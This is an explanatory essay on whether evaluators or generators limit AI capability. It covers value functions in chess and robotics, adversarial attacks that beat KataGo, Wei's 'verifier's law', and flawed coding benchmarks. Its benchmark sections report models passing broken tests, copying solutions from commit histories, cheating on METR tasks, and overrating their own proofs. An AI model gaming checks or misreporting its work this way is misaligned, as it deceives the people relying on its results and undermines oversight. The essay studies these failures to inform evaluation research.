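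| | AlphaZero | Leela Chess Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Policy network alone | 1777 | 2292 |
| Value network alone | 1992 | 2418 |
| Both, with search | 2470 | 2858 |

In both AlphaZero and Leela, the value network plays better than the policy network. But choosing a move with the value network alone requires trying every legal move, which is already a one-move search. AlphaZero's value network took 127 milliseconds per move, compared with 4.5 for its policy network, so some of the value network's advantage may come from the extra computation. In both programs, adding the full search gained more than 400 points over the value network alone. That gain is more than twice the difference between the two networks in AlphaZero and several times the difference in Leela.

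A value function can also be accurate but hard to act on. Without any search, the largest action-value network, with 270 million parameters, reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people. But it sometimes failed to finish games it was winning. When several moves all had a winning chance near 100%, the network's scores did not separate them, and it might switch back and forth between plans that would each have won. Stockfish chose the move in such positions. An accurate reward model that gives nearly equal scores to every likely reply causes a similar problem in training.

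Unfamiliar positions caused a larger drop. A smaller network's rating fell from 2054 against other programs to 1539 in Fischer random chess, which shuffles the pieces' starting squares but keeps almost all the other rules.

How engineers train a value function also matters. *Stop Regressing* (2024) used the same chess data but trained the network on a smoothed distribution of win probabilities around each label. On puzzles, this closed the gap to AlphaZero with search. The 270-million-parameter network, which used this method, solved 95.4% of the puzzles against AlphaZero's 95.6%, but it was weaker in full games, with a tournament rating 171 points lower.

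### Getting a policy out of a value function

In chess, a program can use a value function to score every legal move and pick the best. A robot arm has infinitely many possible movements, so engineers usually train a separate policy to choose high-scoring ones. This step is called policy extraction.

*Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) studies whether learning a value function is the main obstacle in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed record of past behaviour and cannot try anything new during training. Imitation copies the behaviour in the record, including its mistakes. Offline reinforcement learning uses a value function to work out which recorded actions were good, so in principle it can learn from much worse data. In practice it often does worse than imitation, and researchers had usually blamed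 the value function.

Park and colleagues considered two other explanations. The policy might make poor use of the value function, or it might act badly in situations missing from the recorded data. To test the first explanation against a bad value function, they used methods that finish training the value function before training the policy, so they could vary the amount of data for each separately. If more data for the value function raises the score and more data for the policy does not, the value function limits performance.

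They ran 15,488 training runs on eight simulated tasks, with three ways to learn values and three ways to extract a policy. Write Q(s, a) for the estimated value of taking action a in state s, and V(s) for the estimated value of the state. Weighted imitation copies each recorded action with weight

e^(κ(Q(s, a) − V(s))),

so it mostly copies actions that turned out better than expected. The value-gradient method instead adjusts the policy to maximise

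Q(s, policy's action) + α log π(recorded action | s).

The first term moves the policy's action in whatever direction the value function favours, and the second keeps it near the recorded behaviour. The remaining method is best-of-N sampling from an imitation policy. These are some of the scores, averaged over different amounts of data. Within each row, all three methods used the same value functions:

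| Task | Weighted imitation | Value gradient | Best of N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robot | 99 | 191 | 140 |
| Running robot | 71 | 101 | 77 |
| Four-legged robot in a maze, any goal | 51 | 58 | 58 |
| Four-legged robot in a maze, one goal | 12 | 17 | 24 |
| Robot arm using camera images | 23 | 20 | 14 |

The value-gradient method roughly matched or beat weighted imitation in 15 of 16 combinations of task and value-learning method. On the walking task, it nearly doubled the score without improvement in the value function. The policy-extraction method often mattered more than the value-learning method. The main exception was the maze with one goal, where rewards were rare and the recorded routes were long and poor.

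Park and colleagues give three reasons why weighted imitation wastes so much of what the value function has learned. First, it can only produce actions within the range of the recorded ones. Second, a few highly rated actions can dominate training, since an action with weight e^10 counts about 3,000 times as much as one with weight e^2. Third, every weight is positive, so with little data a large network can memorise all the recorded actions, including the bad ones.

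What limited performance also depended on α. In the maze with changing goals, a large α kept the policy close to the record, and more policy data helped most. With a small α, the policy relied heavily on the value function, and more value data helped most. An intermediate α did well across the whole range of data. So if the value function doesn't appear to be the bottleneck, that may only mean the policy isn't using it much.

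### Where the trained policy goes wrong

Park and colleagues tested the remaining explanation by measuring how far a policy's actions were from an expert's in three sets of states: those it had trained on, others from the same dataset, and those it reached when acting for itself. They then let the agents continue learning by trial and error on six tasks. In many of these tasks, performance rose and the policy's actions moved closer to the expert's in the states it reached itself, but its accuracy in the other two sets barely changed.

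The policies had apparently learned about as much as they could from the recorded situations, and were failing after they reached situations outside the recordings. This doesn't show whether the policy or the value function caused the errors, because the extra training updated both.

Another experiment gives clearer evidence that the policy was limiting performance. With the value function frozen, each action the policy proposed was moved a small step in the direction that raised its estimated value. This one-line change improved performance on many tasks, so the value function evidently contained useful information about these states that the policy had not learned. Collecting more varied data also helped, even when the variety came from adding random noise to an expert's actions.

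These experiments suggest that the evaluator is not always the main obstacle, at least for the robots they cover. The policy extraction results apply only to continuous actions, not to games such as chess.

### Errors that build up over long tasks

A year later, in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) removed most of the obstacles found in the earlier study. They used more flexible policies, gave the agents exact measurements instead of camera images, dropped goals that might require unfamiliar behaviour, and recorded up to a billion steps per task, about a thousand times the usual amount. The long tasks were moving a series of cubes with a robot arm, solving two button puzzles, and steering a humanoid robot through a giant maze.

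None of the four standard methods solved every task, and all four failed completely on the cubes. A network 35 times larger did not fix this. The researchers attribute the failures to the horizon, the number of steps between an action and its result.

Most value functions learn by temporal-difference learning, which sets the value of each state to

reward + γ × estimated value of the next state.

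An error in one estimate therefore passes to the state before it, then to the one before that. If each update adds an error of 0.01 and there is no discounting, the errors add up to 40 over 4,000 steps. A 64-step version adds up the actual rewards over the next 64 steps before it uses an estimate, so the same 4,000 steps involve only about 63 estimates and the total error is about 0.6.

Park and colleagues tested this on a combination lock, a row of 256 to 4,096 states with two buttons in each. The correct button moves the agent forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. As the row got longer, the one-step learner's performance fell faster than the 64-step learner's. The one-step learner's value estimates were also much further from the true values, and the errors grew with distance from the goal. Yet its consecutive estimates agreed with each other about as well as the 64-step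 learner's did. Checking whether a value function is consistent from step to step can therefore miss a large error that builds up over many steps.

Long tasks are hard for policies as well. Even with a perfect value function, a policy has to learn which small movement now serves a goal thousands of steps away. A hierarchical policy divides this problem between two networks, one that chooses an intermediate goal and another that chooses movements to reach it. Hierarchical policies helped on different tasks from those where updates like the 64-step ones helped. On the cube tasks, reducing the policy's horizon was necessary for any success.

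SHARSA, the best method overall, shortens both horizons. It draws several intermediate goals from an imitation policy, picks the one its value function rates highest, and uses another imitation policy to get there. SHARSA and a close variant were the only methods to make real progress on all four tasks, but they did not master them all. Both methods assume that the recorded behaviour is nearly optimal over short stretches.

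*Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that learning from fixed-length segments can make good and bad policies impossible to tell apart, even with unlimited data. For example, suppose a robot can pick up a key now or walk past it, and needs the key to open a door 500 steps later. A learner that compares only 100-step segments may not detect any advantage in taking the key.

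The two studies by Park's group are more consistent than their titles suggest. On shorter tasks, policies often failed to use what the value functions had learned. After addressing that, the researchers found errors in the value functions on long tasks, along with further problems in the policies.

### A verifier for doors that look alike

SHARSA uses its evaluator to choose among intermediate goals, while *Learn from What We HAVE* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) uses one to choose among a robot's immediate actions. The robot has to open doors and other objects whose appearance doesn't show how they open. A closed door may look the same whether it opens by pushing or pulling, so the robot has to try an action and learn from the result.

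A generator proposes actions using only the object's current appearance. A verifier called HAVE scores each proposal by comparing it with the robot's earlier actions and their effects. If pulling on the left edge has just failed, similar proposals should score low. The robot carries out the highest-scoring proposal.

A calculation shows why this might help. If a generator is right 90% of the time, a verifier judges actions correctly 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, using the verifier to choose between two proposals raises the success rate to 97%. Further proposals add less and less, and the rate cannot exceed 98.8% because the verifier accepts some bad actions. Li and colleagues also cite Setlur's result that learning a verifier can take less data than imitation.

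In simulation, the robot had 30 steps to open each object, and the verifier chose from 30 proposals at each step. These failure rates are averages over 22 kinds of object:

| Method | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Generator alone | 22.8% |
| Generator that also sees past attempts | 19.7% |
| FlowBotHD, an earlier generator that sees past attempts | 21.9% |
| FlowBotHD with a hand-written consistency check | 6.2% |
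| HAVE, with motion estimated from observations | 6.7% |
| HAVE, with exact motion from the simulator | 2.5% |

Showing the generator past attempts helped only slightly, whereas adding the verifier removed most of the failures. But the best result relies on exact knowledge of how each part of the object moved, which a real robot would not have. The earlier generator also benefited from a simple hand-written filter against repeating what had not worked, and HAVE with estimated motion did about as well as that combination. If every test object counts equally, HAVE did worse, with 5.6% failures against 2.9%.

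HAVE's advantage was smaller on another task, lifting rods with an unknown centre of mass. A generator that saw past attempts failed 30.6% of the time, compared with 32.9% for the ordinary generator with HAVE. Adding HAVE to the generator that saw past attempts cut failures to 29.4%. With an idealised source of proposals, failures fell to 4.8%, which suggests that the generator was the main limit. On unfamiliar objects, the idealised proposals reduced failures only from 28.1% to 24.5%, so better proposals were not enough there.

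In another test, on a real door that could open in four ways, HAVE opened the door more often and in fewer steps than the alternatives, but there were only five trials for each way of opening.

### Beating superhuman Go programs

All of these results measure average performance, but a value function that is excellent on average can still fail badly. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) showed this with KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its policy network learned to copy the moves its search selected, and its value network learned to predict who would win.

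Researchers trained an adversary that played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could query its network but not see the weights. The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. This adversary won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. A hand-written rule about when to pass stopped the trick completely.

They then trained another adversary against the repaired program, using about 14% of the computation that had gone into KataGo. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. Without search, KataGo lost every game. Searching helped, but not enough:

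| Positions KataGo searched per move | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|
| 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move. Searching 10 million takes over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The adversary that attacked KataGo played Go poorly enough that amateurs could beat it. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack from the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help to beat a top-ranked KataGo program more than 90% of the time.

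In a typical lost game, KataGo's value function put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often changed only one move before the capture. The adversary's value function was less confident and changed more gradually. It had trained on games of this kind, so a network of broadly similar design could learn to judge these positions better. KataGo's self-play had included too few of them.

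In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where the attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new version that searched only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further. Using a variation of the same attack, it won 47% of games against that version at 4,096 positions per move and 17.5% at 100,000. The new attack took more computation than the original for each gain in win rate, so with enough training of this kind, exploiting KataGo might eventually take too much computation to be practical.

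The attack on KataGo shows that an evaluator can be unreliable against an opponent even when the reward is known exactly. The attack also fooled KataGo's policy network, which chose the losing moves when the program played without search.

### When the reward is uncertain too

A robot that tidies a flat might learn its reward from the owner's comparisons of tidy and untidy rooms. It would still have to predict consequences, so it would face the same problems with long tasks and unfamiliar situations. Some of the remedies would also work less well. The 64-step method reduces error by replacing estimated values with recorded rewards, but here those rewards are themselves estimates from a reward model. If the model overrates each step by 0.01, the total over 4,000 steps is 40 too high, however few estimates the value function uses.

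The difference between extraction methods should carry over to the tidying robot, since a robot can fail to use a good evaluator well whatever the source of its reward. The case for following the value function closely is weaker. In the experiments by Park and colleagues, a policy that did so could exploit only mistakes about the consequences of actions. The tidying robot could also exploit mistakes about what its owner wants, for instance by pushing everything under the bed, so the best setting of α would probably keep it closer to recorded behaviour.

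The chess result, in which learning to evaluate took no more data than learning to act, is the least applicable to household robots. Stockfish could label 40 million positions with fairly accurate values, but no owner can rate that many rooms that accurately. HAVE also learned from scores that the simulator calculated using the correct action. A household robot can detect some outcomes, such as whether a door has opened, but it can't always tell whether its owner is pleased.

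The failures in Go should carry over fully to a robot with a learned reward, because an adversary, or the robot's own planner, would have more mistakes to find. These failures would also be harder to repair. KataGo's developers could add the troublesome positions to its training and let the program play on from them, because the rules would always determine who had won. If the robot's reward model gives a high score to a strange arrangement of the flat, a person has to inspect the flat to judge whether the score is right.

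## How far capability depends on having a cheap check

If evaluation is the main obstacle to capable agents, AI should improve fastest at tasks that already have a reliable check requiring almost no time or effort. For example, a computer can score a finished game of Go almost instantly, whereas a person needs several minutes to inspect a flat.

### Verifier's law

Wei made this prediction in July 2025 under the name "verifier's law". It holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify. He lists five conditions that make a task verifiable:

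- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
- Many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
- The result of the check closely tracks real quality.
- The check can rank solutions, not just pass or fail them.

Neural networks learn through a very large number of small corrections, and these conditions allow more corrections, with more information in each. Wei's main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which language models propose programs and a computer scores them. One of its problems was finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons of side 1. A computer can measure any proposed arrangement instantly, and a slightly smaller outer hexagon scores slightly better.

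Wei also gives examples of tasks whose solutions take longer to check than to propose. Fact-checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can invent a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years. For some tasks, preparing an answer key or a good set of tests first makes each later check trivial.

Neither ease of training nor verifiability has a unit of measurement, so "proportional" can't be meant literally. The law is also limited to tasks that are "possible to solve", which excludes many counterexamples. Factoring a 1,000-digit number, for example, meets the first four conditions, but nobody expects AI to do it soon. The claim that evaluators are the main obstacle can be true only if AI improves quickly when an easy check is available and slowly when one isn't.

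### Training on answers that a program can mark

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards makes the most direct use of easy checks. The model writes, say, 16 solutions to a problem. A program compares each final answer with an answer key, or runs the model's code on tests, and gives a reward of 1 or 0. Group Relative Policy Optimization, a widely used algorithm, then makes solutions that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. If four of the 16 are right, the average is 0.25, so each right solution counts for +0.75 and each wrong one for −0.25, before rescaling. If all 16 are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

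The Chinese company DeepSeek made this approach famous in January 2025 with its reasoning model R1. It trained the first version, R1-Zero, with rule-based checks instead of neural reward models. DeepSeek said that a policy may learn to exploit a neural reward model during large-scale training, and that retraining the reward model takes extra resources and complicates the process. The finished R1 also used reward models for general requests, where no rule could distinguish a helpful reply from an unhelpful one.

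According to *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), rewarding correct final answers took language models from poor to near-perfect results in one year on AIME and HMMT, mathematics competitions that mainly mark the final answer. But models trained this way still frequently wrote invalid proofs and often approved proofs with obvious logical flaws. The models improved most at what the program had checked, as the law predicts.

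A check that is easy to run is not enough if the model almost never passes it. A model that solves a problem once in a million attempts would need about 700,000 attempts for an even chance of getting at least one reward. Wei's fifth condition matters here because such a model can learn from a check that scores near misses above nonsense.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Most mathematical research does not produce a final answer that can be compared with an answer key. But if the whole argument is written as a formal proof in a language such as Lean, a computer can check every step. Few evaluators are more reliable, because the check rejects an argument with a missing step, however long or fluent it is.

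OpenAI's results during 2026 show the difference an easy check makes. In February it ran an internal model on the ten research problems in the First Proof challenge. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that correctness on these problems is hard to establish without expert review. After specialists reviewed the attempts, OpenAI concluded that at least five were probably correct and that one it had been confident about was wrong, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*.

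In August OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, this time with Lean proofs. Willison (2026) reported that each result had cost less than $2,000, and remarked that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent that much on without success.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 AI-generated math manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that each result took, on average, about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. The release included Lean versions of many of the proofs. OpenAI warned that some of the results without Lean versions could contain problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

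OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts related to his field. He found seven of them relevant, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

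By late November about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, an MIT mathematician, expected most of the results to be right or fixable, but thought some of the remaining proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wanted OpenAI to publish the problems its model had failed to solve.

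The failures matter because the model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model solves 400 of 4,000 problems and writes a plausible but wrong proof for each of the others. A checker that accepts every correct proof and just 3% of wrong ones would accept 108 wrong proofs, more than a fifth of everything it accepted. Lean would accept almost none. If the model solved fewer problems, the same 3% error rate would make wrong proofs an even larger share of those accepted.

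Formal checking also takes time. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to find its claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, and another 17 to formalise and verify it. Much of formalising is itself generation, because a person or a program has to write the formal proof before a computer can check it.

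noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that Lean guarantees only that the formal statement has been proved, not that it matches the conjecture people care about. If a mistake in a definition means that no object can satisfy it, every claim about such objects becomes provable. For this reason, the Lean project's public leaderboard uses a program to verify solutions but puts each newly submitted problem through a careful review. A Lean check also can't establish whether a theorem is interesting.

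The October release is mixed evidence for the law. AI has advanced very quickly in mathematics, which has an excellent check that is easy to run. But most of the main results came out without that check, and if Sutherland is right, most of them are still sound or nearly so. The model could evidently write proofs faster than OpenAI could formalise them.

### Research engineering and research judgement

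A single project can contain both kinds of task. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when tables of data have changed in ways that make a model's predictions unreliable. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model usage and access to GPUs. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as if reviewing for a leading conference.

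The agents did the engineering themselves, with human help on only one bug in the software that ran them. They repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and compiled finished papers. Nine of the 11 collaborators who had made predictions about this had expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with reasonable ideas, similar to the authors' own first approaches, but dropped the ambitious ones after small and unconvincing experiments. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both used less than half of their budgets. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw much the same failures.

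The law predicts this pattern. When a program crashes, it produces an error within seconds that both training and the agent's own trial and error can use as feedback, but no similar automatic check exists for whether a research direction is dull. Because the same agent did both kinds of work, the difference cannot be explained by one model being better than another.

It doesn't rule out that choosing a research direction is harder for other reasons, such as needing more knowledge or originality. One of the failures also fits the law badly. Both papers ran onto a tenth page when the limit was nine, and the conference would have rejected them for that without review. Few requirements are easier to check than a page count. The agents had been told the limit and had the tools to measure the length of their papers, but they weren't in the habit of checking.

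The study covers only two papers. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. But the released reviews quote specific faults that don't read like matters of taste.

### Abilities that nobody marked

Language models can write a letter of condolence, summarise a meeting or explain a joke. They learned much of this by imitating human text, without an evaluator for these tasks. In Kirgis's experiment, the agents' literature reviews impressed the original authors, although a literature review has no answer key.

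A defender of the law could reply that imitation also has an easy check, because each predicted token can be compared immediately with the real next token, across trillions of tokens. Wei's conditions therefore hold for next-token prediction, but they don't hold for the letter of condolence. If any task counts as verifiable once people have written enough examples of it, the law reduces to the claim that AI learns what it has good data for, which has little to do with evaluators.

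Training with verifiable rewards also relies heavily on imitation. The program that checks the answers can only reinforce solutions that the model already produces occasionally, and the model usually reaches that point by imitating text.

Persuasion is a harder case for the law, because only people can judge it. In 2024 the psychologist Thomas Costello and his colleagues had people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, and their belief fell by about a fifth on average. Nobody is known to have trained that model on whether listeners changed their minds. Training on human comparisons may have helped, since raters probably prefer more convincing replies.

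Persuasion meets some of Wei's conditions. A listener's change of mind is the ground truth, just as the diner's opinion is for scrambled eggs, and a company could measure it across millions of users. The measurements would be slow and noisy, but a large number of them can still train an evaluator. It is much harder to check whether the listener was right to change their mind.

In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model wrote proofs for five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, in ordinary language and without a formal checker. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports that three former medallists graded the proofs. A month earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had said that such problems were out of reach, partly because nobody could hire enough people to grade the proofs that training would require. The result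 is evidence against the need for a formal checker, but OpenAI did not disclose how it trained the model, so training may still have relied on some other evaluator.

An easy check seems to matter less for reaching ordinary human performance than for exceeding it. People have written millions of competent letters and summaries that a system can imitate, but it has no examples of a hexagon packing better than the best one known. To find one, it has to try things nobody has done and check which of them worked.

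### Which tasks become benchmarks

Wei supports the law by pointing out that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify, and that AI has so far solved most of those. He adds that virtually every popular benchmark of the past ten years meets his first four conditions, and that a benchmark that didn't meet them would struggle to become popular. This weakens his evidence, because popular benchmarks then include few hard-to-verify tasks for comparison.

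Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of task, half easy to check and half hard to check, and AI has solved 60% of each half. Suppose also that researchers have built benchmarks for 90% of the easy-to-check tasks and 5% of the hard-to-check ones. The list of solved benchmarks would then contain 270 easy-to-check tasks and 15 hard-to-check ones. About 95% of the list would be easy to check, even though ease of checking makes no difference to progress in this example.

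A fairer test would compare the share of benchmarks solved in each group. But the comparison would be rough, because there are only 25 benchmarks for tasks that take a lot of work to check, and each score would depend on human graders who disagree. NeurIPS, a major AI conference, has twice had two committees review the same papers independently. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that a new committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

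Evaluations of AI research show the same imbalance. Kirgis and colleagues list 15 earlier evaluations and demonstrations, of which 12 scored the work automatically and three relied on human reviewers. Human review is prone to selection bias, because a developer can submit many generated papers and announce only the ones that are accepted.

Tasks that are easy to check also tend to have other advantages. Programming has a huge number of public worked examples, customers who will pay for it, and researchers who do it every day. Any of these could explain part of AI's rapid progress in programming. Separating their effects from the effect of easy checking would require a field with the same advantages but no tests, and such a field may not exist.

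### Tests that reject correct programs

Even in programming, automated checks are less reliable than they look. SWE-bench takes reports of real bugs and missing features from 12 open-source Python projects. The model has to change the code without seeing the tests, and it passes if the tests for the change succeed and nothing else breaks. Many of the original problems were unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, with three engineers on each problem. OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of programming ability.

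In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each one. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4%, which is 82 problems:

| Flaw | Share of the 138 audited problems |
|---|---|
| Tests demand details that the description doesn't mention | 35.5% |
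| Tests check for features that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other | 5.1% |

In one problem, the tests import a function called "get_annotation". The description never gives that name, so an otherwise correct solution fails if it names the function something else. Another problem's description covers only one of three bugs that the programmers fixed together, but the tests cover all three.

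The 59.4% error rate is for problems chosen because a strong model had trouble with them, so it overstates the rate for the whole benchmark. But the 82 faulty problems are still 16.4% of the full 500. A model that solved every problem except these would score 83.6%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. Most of the apparent room for improvement came from errors in the check.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter that was missing from the problem description, but the model's written reasoning included information about it from the software's release notes. All the frontier models that OpenAI tested could reproduce specific details of some problems or their solutions, which means that this material was in their training data. Even a perfect test suite would not have detected this, because a memorised solution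 works as well as an original one.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation later that year. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 tasks to be broken, and a separate group of engineers judged 249 to be broken. An independent audit, described in the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15% to 24% of the tasks can't be solved as written.

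The best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, passing only the sound ones would give a score of at most 70%, so the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of the broken tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. The model may have passed others by remembering their solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

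If engineers also use such tests for training, a test that is too strict withholds reward from good work, which slows learning and may teach a model to guess the names the test expects. A test that is too weak rewards bad work, and the policy will learn to produce it. METR ran into this second problem when it measured models that cheated on its tasks.

The audits also show that a check can take a lot of work to build even when it takes almost none to run. Selecting the problems for SWE-bench Verified took about 5,000 expert reviews, and the audit took at least another 800. Better models reduce this work because they can now inspect tests and flag likely faults. OpenAI also points to GDPval, an evaluation for which experts write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the solutions. OpenAI calls this approach resource-intensive but increasingly necessary.

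### Teaching a model to mark proofs

If people can't write a program that checks a task, they can try to train a model to check it. One method is to give the model a rubric, a written list of grading criteria. *DeepSeekMath-V2* does this for proofs in ordinary language, which have no answer key.

Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 competition problems that require proofs, had a model attempt them, and paid mathematicians to grade a sample. The rubric gives 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound one with small errors or gaps, and 0 to one with a fatal flaw. They then trained a verifier to write a list of faults followed by a grade, and rewarded it with

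1 − |its grade − the mathematician's grade|.

Under this reward, a verifier can earn full marks for giving a bad proof the right grade, even if the faults it reports don't exist. So the researchers trained a meta-verifier to check whether the reported faults are real and justify the grade. When the reward included the meta-verifier's score, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, as measured by the meta-verifier itself, and the verifier's grades stayed as accurate as before.

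Next they trained a generator, using the verifier as its reward model. Left to assess its own proofs, the generator tended to call them correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. The researchers therefore made it grade each proof after writing it, and gave the proof 76% of the weight in the reward and the honesty of the self-assessment 24%. If the accompanying analysis is sound, the formula gives these rewards:

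| Verifier's grade for the proof | Generator's own grade | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Admitting a failure always pays better than hiding it, and fixing the proof pays better still.

As the generator improved, its errors became harder to find, and the verifier needed new training examples. Mathematicians first labelled these with help from the verifier's analyses, but the labelling later became automatic. The verifier analysed each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier judged whether the reported faults were real. A proof with no confirmed fault got a grade of 1. A proof with enough confirmed faults got the lowest grade that those analyses had given, and the system discarded unclear cases or sent them to people. Automatic labelling completely replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training,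 and in spot checks its labels agreed well with experts' judgments. The method works because confirming a reported fault is easier than finding one, as in code review.

The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs, so the results are better evidence than the paper's comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on easier problems. DeepSeek's own verifier graded the proofs in that comparison, and only DeepSeek's model had been trained to get high scores from it.

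Checking proofs took a lot of computation in this system. On the hardest problems, the system began with 64 proofs and analysed each one 64 times, making 4,096 analyses before the first revision. A proof counted as finished only when it passed all 64 checks. Shao and colleagues used computation and expert labels to get a reliable evaluator, in a field where experts nearly always agree on whether a proof is right.

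Open-ended research has no such agreement, and so far AI reviewers have helped less there. The agents in Kirgis's experiment could send drafts to a separate copy of the model, which was given only the finished paper and a conference review form. This reviewer never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the faults that the human experts later found, but mixed them in with minor complaints. The agents treated all the criticisms as about equally important, and responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of changing direction. When one outside tool reviewed an early draft favorably, both agents gave that review too much weight.

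Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI may be better at judging research than at producing it, in which case reinforcement learning against an AI reviewer could bring quick progress. They note that both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record. Testing the same reviewers on a mixture of strong and weak papers would help show whether they can tell good research from bad. Even a reviewer that passed this test might become less accurate once agents had trained on its verdicts. A dull paper with a persuasive introduction has no incorrect line that a reviewer could point to, as a faulty proof does.

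## Whether to improve the evaluator, the generator or neither alone

Suppose a company has an agent that answers research questions and a verifier that checks the answers, and it can improve only one of them. The agent is right 1% of the time. The verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones. Out of 100,000 answers, 1,000 are right and 99,000 are wrong, so the verifier accepts 900 right answers and 990 wrong ones. Only about 48% of the accepted answers are right, even though about 99% of the verifier's judgments are correct.

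### Two ways to reach 90%

Let p be the share of answers that are right, t the share of right answers that the verifier accepts, and f the share of wrong ones that it accepts. The odds that an accepted answer is right are

p / (1 − p) × t / f.

Making the generator right ten times as often raises the first fraction about tenfold, and making the verifier's false acceptances ten times rarer raises the second tenfold. Either change increases the share of accepted answers that are right to about 90%, and both together increase it to 99%. If the only change were that the verifier accepted every right answer, instead of 90% of them, the share would rise only to 50%.

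More sampling does not change this share at all. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves a formula for a system that makes N attempts, submits a random accepted answer, and fails if the verifier accepts none. Its chance of submitting a right answer is

(pt / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N),

where s = pt + (1 − p)f is the share of all answers that the verifier accepts. The second factor approaches 1 as N grows, and the first stays where it is. For the company, the formula gives these chances of submitting a right answer:

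| Attempts | Original system | Generator ten times better | False acceptances ten times rarer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8% | 59% | 9% |
| 100 | 41% | 91% | 57% |
| 1,000 | 48% | 91% | 90% |

The two improvements have almost the same ceiling, but the better generator reaches it with about a tenth of the attempts. If attempts take little time or money, the company should choose whichever improvement costs less to develop. But if each attempt takes a week of laboratory work, the better generator is worth much more.

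### Where repeated sampling stops helping

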